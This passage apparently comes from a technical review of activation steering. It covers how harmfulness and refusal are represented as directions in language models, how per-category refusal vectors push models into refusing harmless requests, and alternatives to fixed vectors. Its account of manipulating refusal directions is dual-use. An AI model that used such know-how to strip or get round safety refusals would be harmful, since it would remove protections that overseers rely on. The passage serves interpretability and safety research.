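They prove that the ideal step determines the size of the sideways push but not which kind of sector the push falls in. The same step can come from different mixtures of concepts, and a push that helps in one mixture can hurt in another. Two inputs may therefore respond differently even if the vector is equally well aligned with the ideal step for both. Gao and colleagues report evidence for this structure across 100 concepts and several models. The limit applies to predictions made from the difference between activations alone, and running the steered model would reveal the outcome.

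Braun attributes steering failures to behaviours that don't have a single direction, whereas Gao and colleagues assume that every concept has a fixed direction and attribute the failures to overlap between those directions. Both accounts predict that different training pairs will give different directions, so we can't use Braun's correlations to choose between them.

### Many kinds of harm

The label "harmful" covers requests that have little in common, such as fraud and harassment, so their average may fit none of them well. If three kinds of harm lie at (3, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 3), with harmless text at the origin, the difference of means is (1, 1, 1). Subtracting it from the first kind gives (2, −1, −1), which removes only a third of the harm and pushes the other two coordinates below their harmless value of 0.

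*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm and found high accuracy in two models. But with only ten prompts for each kind, a probe could do well by detecting the topic, so the results don't establish that the models represent 55 kinds of harmfulness.

Recognising harm is also different from refusing a request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a direction for each. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations for harmful requests clustered together whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the last token before the reply, activations clustered by whether the model refused, so harmless requests that it wrongly refused lay near the harmful requests that it refused.

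Adding either the harmfulness vector or the refusal vector makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues followed harmless instructions with a question about whether they could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness vector changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". The first result is stronger evidence than the second, because the refusal vector might itself make the word "No" more likely.

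Three further measurements suggest how separate the two are:

- **In a multilingual model,** *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) found that the harm direction had a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 with the change that accompanies refusal, at every layer. When the harm vector was added at layer 10, its effect faded before the output. The vector was also 37.4 units long in English but only 22 to 25 in the Indic languages tested, so a vector of the English length would be at least 1.5 times too long for them.
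- **For refusal and moral judgment,** Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured similarities of 0.08 in Llama-3.1, 0.10 in OLMo-3 and 0.32 in Qwen2.5 at the token just before the reply. Activations there effectively vary in only 8 to 15 dimensions, where unrelated directions can easily reach 0.4. The low values are what one would expect if the directions are unrelated, so they don't show that the model actively keeps them apart.
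- **In a causal test on OLMo-3,** Reblitz-Richardson swapped increasingly large parts of the model's moral representation between 42 matched pairs of requests. The effect on moral judgment grew with the size of the swapped part, but the effect on refusal levelled off at that of a single harm direction. Llama's refusals depended on broader moral content, so the result doesn't hold for every model.

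A vector that makes a model refuse more may therefore leave the model's assessment of harm unchanged. *HARC* (2026) addresses this by fine-tuning the model to couple its harmfulness and refusal directions, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability.

### Several directions, one effect

Refusal doesn't have a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a refusal vector for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests that treat the model as human. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and some were close to perpendicular.

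These figures partly result from the method, because most of the vectors start from the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages for two categories and the harmless set were equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two vectors would have a similarity of exactly 0.5. A typical similarity therefore means that two categories are about as different from each other as each is from harmless prompts.

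Adding the vectors had nearly the same effect whichever category they came from. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 prompts that should be refused and 100 that should be answered, chosen so that the unsteered model refused half of each. The table shows the share refused after steering:

| Requests used to build the vector | Gemma 2, should refuse | Gemma 2, should answer | Llama 3, should refuse | Llama 3, should answer |
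|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 100% | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Treat the model as human | 100% | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Beyond the model's abilities | 98% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Incomplete | 92% | 94% | 65% | 70% |

The vector makes the model refuse both the prompts it should refuse and the prompts it should answer, so the share of correct decisions stays close to 50%. The steering here was strong enough to hide differences between the vectors, but the two refusal rates also rose together at lower strengths. The wording of the refusals did differ between vectors. For example, the vector from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, while the vectors from unsafe requests produced warnings about harm or illegality. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) had already shown that adding a refusal vector can make a model decline to list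 the health benefits of yoga.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes refusal as a *cone* of up to five dimensions. The cone contains every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with weights of zero or more, and each vector in it strengthens refusal. Because no weight is negative, the opposite of a vector in the cone lies outside it.

Finding several different vectors that steer refusal does not by itself show that a model has several mechanisms for refusal. Suppose refusal depends only on the sum of two coordinates. Adding (1, 0) or (0, 1) then has the same effect on refusal, although the two vectors are perpendicular.

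### What can replace a fixed vector?

The alternatives differ in whether they can set a value, swap two values, or both:

| Method | Can set a value | Can swap two values | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed vector | Yes, but may overshoot | No | Side effects on unrelated features |
| Affine map | Yes, exactly | Yes | A full matrix needs much more data |
| Fixed rotation | No | Yes | Changes a second coordinate too |
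| Fixed step along a kernel curve | Yes | No, if the map back is exact | Extra computation and an approximate inverse |
| Input-dependent change | Yes | Yes | Training, or errors in reading the input |

**Affine maps** can remove the overshoot. Let n be a vector of length 1 in the honesty direction and t the desired value. The map

x + (t − n·x)n

adds exactly as much as each input needs. With t = 1, it adds 2 to a dishonest reply at −1 and nothing to an honest one at +1. The reflection described earlier swaps the two values instead. Both maps need only a direction and one number. Fitting a full matrix for activations with 4,096 entries means estimating almost 17 million numbers, and many different matrices would fit 250 training pairs perfectly. Braun presents this as a trade-off, because a simple method may be unable to represent the right change while a flexible one may learn accidents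 of the training data. Braun names several methods that use matrices but doesn't test them.

A half-turn can swap two values, which adding a fixed vector can't do, but it also reverses the second coordinate, taking (1, 3) to (−1, −3). A fixed rotation about the midpoint between the values can't set them both to "honest", because points on opposite sides of the midpoint stay opposite. To turn every input towards "honest", the angle would have to depend on where the input starts.

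**Kernel-based curves** suit activations that lie on a bent surface. The method in *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) converts an activation into a few new coordinates, built from products of two or three of its entries. It adds the difference between the two groups' averages in those coordinates, then converts the result back. A straight step in the new coordinates becomes a curved path in the original space. The conversion loses part of the activation, which the method then adds back. If the new coordinates contain no products, the method reduces to ordinary linear steering.

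Raval and colleagues tested steering along a curved path on artificial data with two groups of points on a sphere in 512 dimensions. At high curvature, the curved path strayed about a third as far from the surface as the straight one, and the advantage shrank as the surface became flatter. In two small language models, they report better results than linear steering on several safety-related behaviours and on many emotional traits, though not on all of them.

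They also report that activations are curved, citing a difference between distances along a learned surface and straight-line distances in the coordinates of an autoencoder (a network that compresses activations and rebuilds them). As they define it, this measure can't establish curvature by itself. If the autoencoder's coordinates were just the activations halved, distances measured on the rebuilt activations would be twice the straight-line distances in those coordinates, even on a flat surface.

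Steering along a kernel curve can't toggle a value either. The proof about swaps still applies after a change of coordinates, as long as the method adds the same vector for every input and converts the result back to the original coordinates exactly.

**Input-dependent steering** avoids this limit. The simplest version reads the current value with a probe, then chooses what to add. In the honesty example, adding 2 only when the value is negative makes it positive without overshooting. Adding 2 when the value is negative and subtracting 2 when it is positive toggles it. The steering can be only as reliable as the probe. If a truth probe inverts on negated statements, the system would push those statements the wrong way.

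Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *MetaSteer*, learn the dependence on context instead. They train small changes to the matrices that control attention, using preferred and rejected responses for many concepts. The changes are fixed after training, but their effect on an activation varies with the surrounding text. They compared the method with the best existing one on each of three benchmarks, which test steering towards a concept, a language and a personality trait. Each cell gives the score of the existing method, followed by that of MetaSteer:

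| Model | Concept (AxBench) | Language (CLaS-Bench) | Personality (PersonalityBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97, 1.62 | 67.8, 75.4 | 4.94, 4.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.32, 1.55 | 84.5, 87.2 | 4.95, 4.93 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.05, 1.51 | 81.1, 85.8 | 4.92, 4.95 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.24, 1.52 | 94.0, 94.7 | 4.93, 4.98 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.35, 1.57 | 62.6, 72.5 | 4.95, 4.92 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.53, 1.59 | 80.4, 81.6 | 4.94, 4.95 |

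MetaSteer is clearly better than the existing method on concepts in most of the models, but the two are practically tied on personality. In Gemma-2-2B, the gain on the concept benchmark came with a drop in the score for following the user's instruction, from 1.77 to 1.47. The existing method on that benchmark is a written prompt, so these results don't measure the gain over a plain steering vector.

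Jafari and colleagues also give a formula that shows when a plain vector should be enough. Let h be the final activation, and let u₊ and u₋ be the readout's stored vectors for the preferred and rejected tokens. The difference between the two tokens' log-probabilities is

h·(u₊ − u₋).

If the choice is always between the same two tokens, such as "Yes" and "No", the most efficient vector to add just before the readout is u₊ − u₋ for every input. If the preferred and rejected tokens change between questions, so does the best vector.
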